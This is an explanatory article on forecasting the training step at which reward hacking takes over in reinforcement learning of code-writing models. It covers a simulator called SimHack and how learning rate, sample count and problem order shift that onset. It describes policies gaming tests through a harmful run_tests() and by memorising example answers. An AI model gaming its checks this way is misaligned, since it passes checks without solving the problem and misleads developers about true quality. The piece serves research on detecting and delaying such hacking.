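The predicted order of the eight recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real order, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. The two zeros in the first row probably mean that hacking never became dominant at the lower learning rate, because Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset when that happens. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

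The last column shows that a stopping step can be unreliable even when the optimizer stays the same. The median of five runs differed from the median of five more runs with the same recipe by almost a quarter on average. This variation also exaggerates SimHack's lead, because its forecast averages over 100 simulations while the baseline uses only five runs.

### What moves the onset

A lower learning rate makes each update smaller, so hacking takes more steps to spread. It also slows genuine learning, so delaying hacking doesn't guarantee a better policy when the developer stops.

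Sampling more answers per problem tends to make hacking take over in fewer training steps, because training can reinforce a hack only after the policy has produced one. If 1% of answers are hacks, 16 answers to a problem include at least one hack 15% of the time, and 64 answers do so 47% of the time. But a step with 64 answers per problem also uses four times as many samples as a step with 16, so if hacking took over in half as many steps, the policy would still have produced twice as many answers by then.

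The order of the problems matters because training compares each answer with the others for the same problem. If a share p of the answers earn the full reward and the rest earn nothing, each rewarded answer gets a training signal of

√((1 − p)/p).

A hack that is the only success among 16 answers gets a signal of 3.9. If half of the answers succeed, each success gets a signal of 1, and if all of them do, the signal is zero. Hacks therefore get the strongest signal on hard problems, where few answers are correct. Deng and colleagues suggest this is one reason that starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders did, because that order puts the hard problems together at the end.

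It also helps explain why the hacking rate before training doesn't determine the onset. In the experiments, a policy that hacked more at the start sometimes took much longer to reach the halfway mark than one that rarely hacked. The timing depends on which problems the hacks occur on, what competes with them there, how readily they spread to other problems, and whether an early hack happens to be sampled.

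Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four problem orders that it predicted would delay hacking. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, one of which deliberately put hack-prone problems first. Before hacking began, the share of programs that were correct and free of hacks was 4.7% higher in relative terms, so the delay didn't come from learning less.

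### What the forecast can't cover

The ten small runs used about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the larger model uses about 49, so SimHack appears to save compute if it avoids at least three runs. But this leaves out the compute needed to measure the larger model's starting behaviour. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of the 992 problems, or about a million in total, about 20 times as many as an average-length run with default settings produces. Generating answers takes less compute than training on them, and the same answers can be reused for every recipe that starts from the same model, so the method makes most sense for a developer who wants to compare many recipes.

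The forecast also needs known loopholes and a detector that recognizes their use. If the larger model discovers an exploit that the smaller one never tried, the small runs contain no evidence of how it spreads. Pan and colleagues found this kind of threshold. A new set of problems also requires new small runs, because the simulator learns separate values for each problem. Deng and colleagues refitted the simulator for the one other loophole they tested, which let the policy memorize the example answers shown in the prompt.

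A developer who wants to stop before hacking takes over in most runs needs an estimate earlier than the median onset. Deng and colleagues also predicted the step by which a fifth of runs would have reached the onset, and penalized overestimates four times as heavily as equal underestimates. SimHack's average loss was 7.9%, only slightly lower than the 8.3% for estimates from five real runs.

Even a perfect forecast of the onset would not show when true quality peaks. The detector counts a working program as a hack if it comes with a harmful run_tests(), so the onset can come while many programs still solve their problems. The opposite problem is probably more common, because quality can fall long before half of the answers are hacks. In the main run by Beigi and colleagues, quality peaked about 60 steps before hacks made up even a sustained quarter of the programs. A developer with a forecast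 onset of step 200 should therefore start checking true quality well before then.
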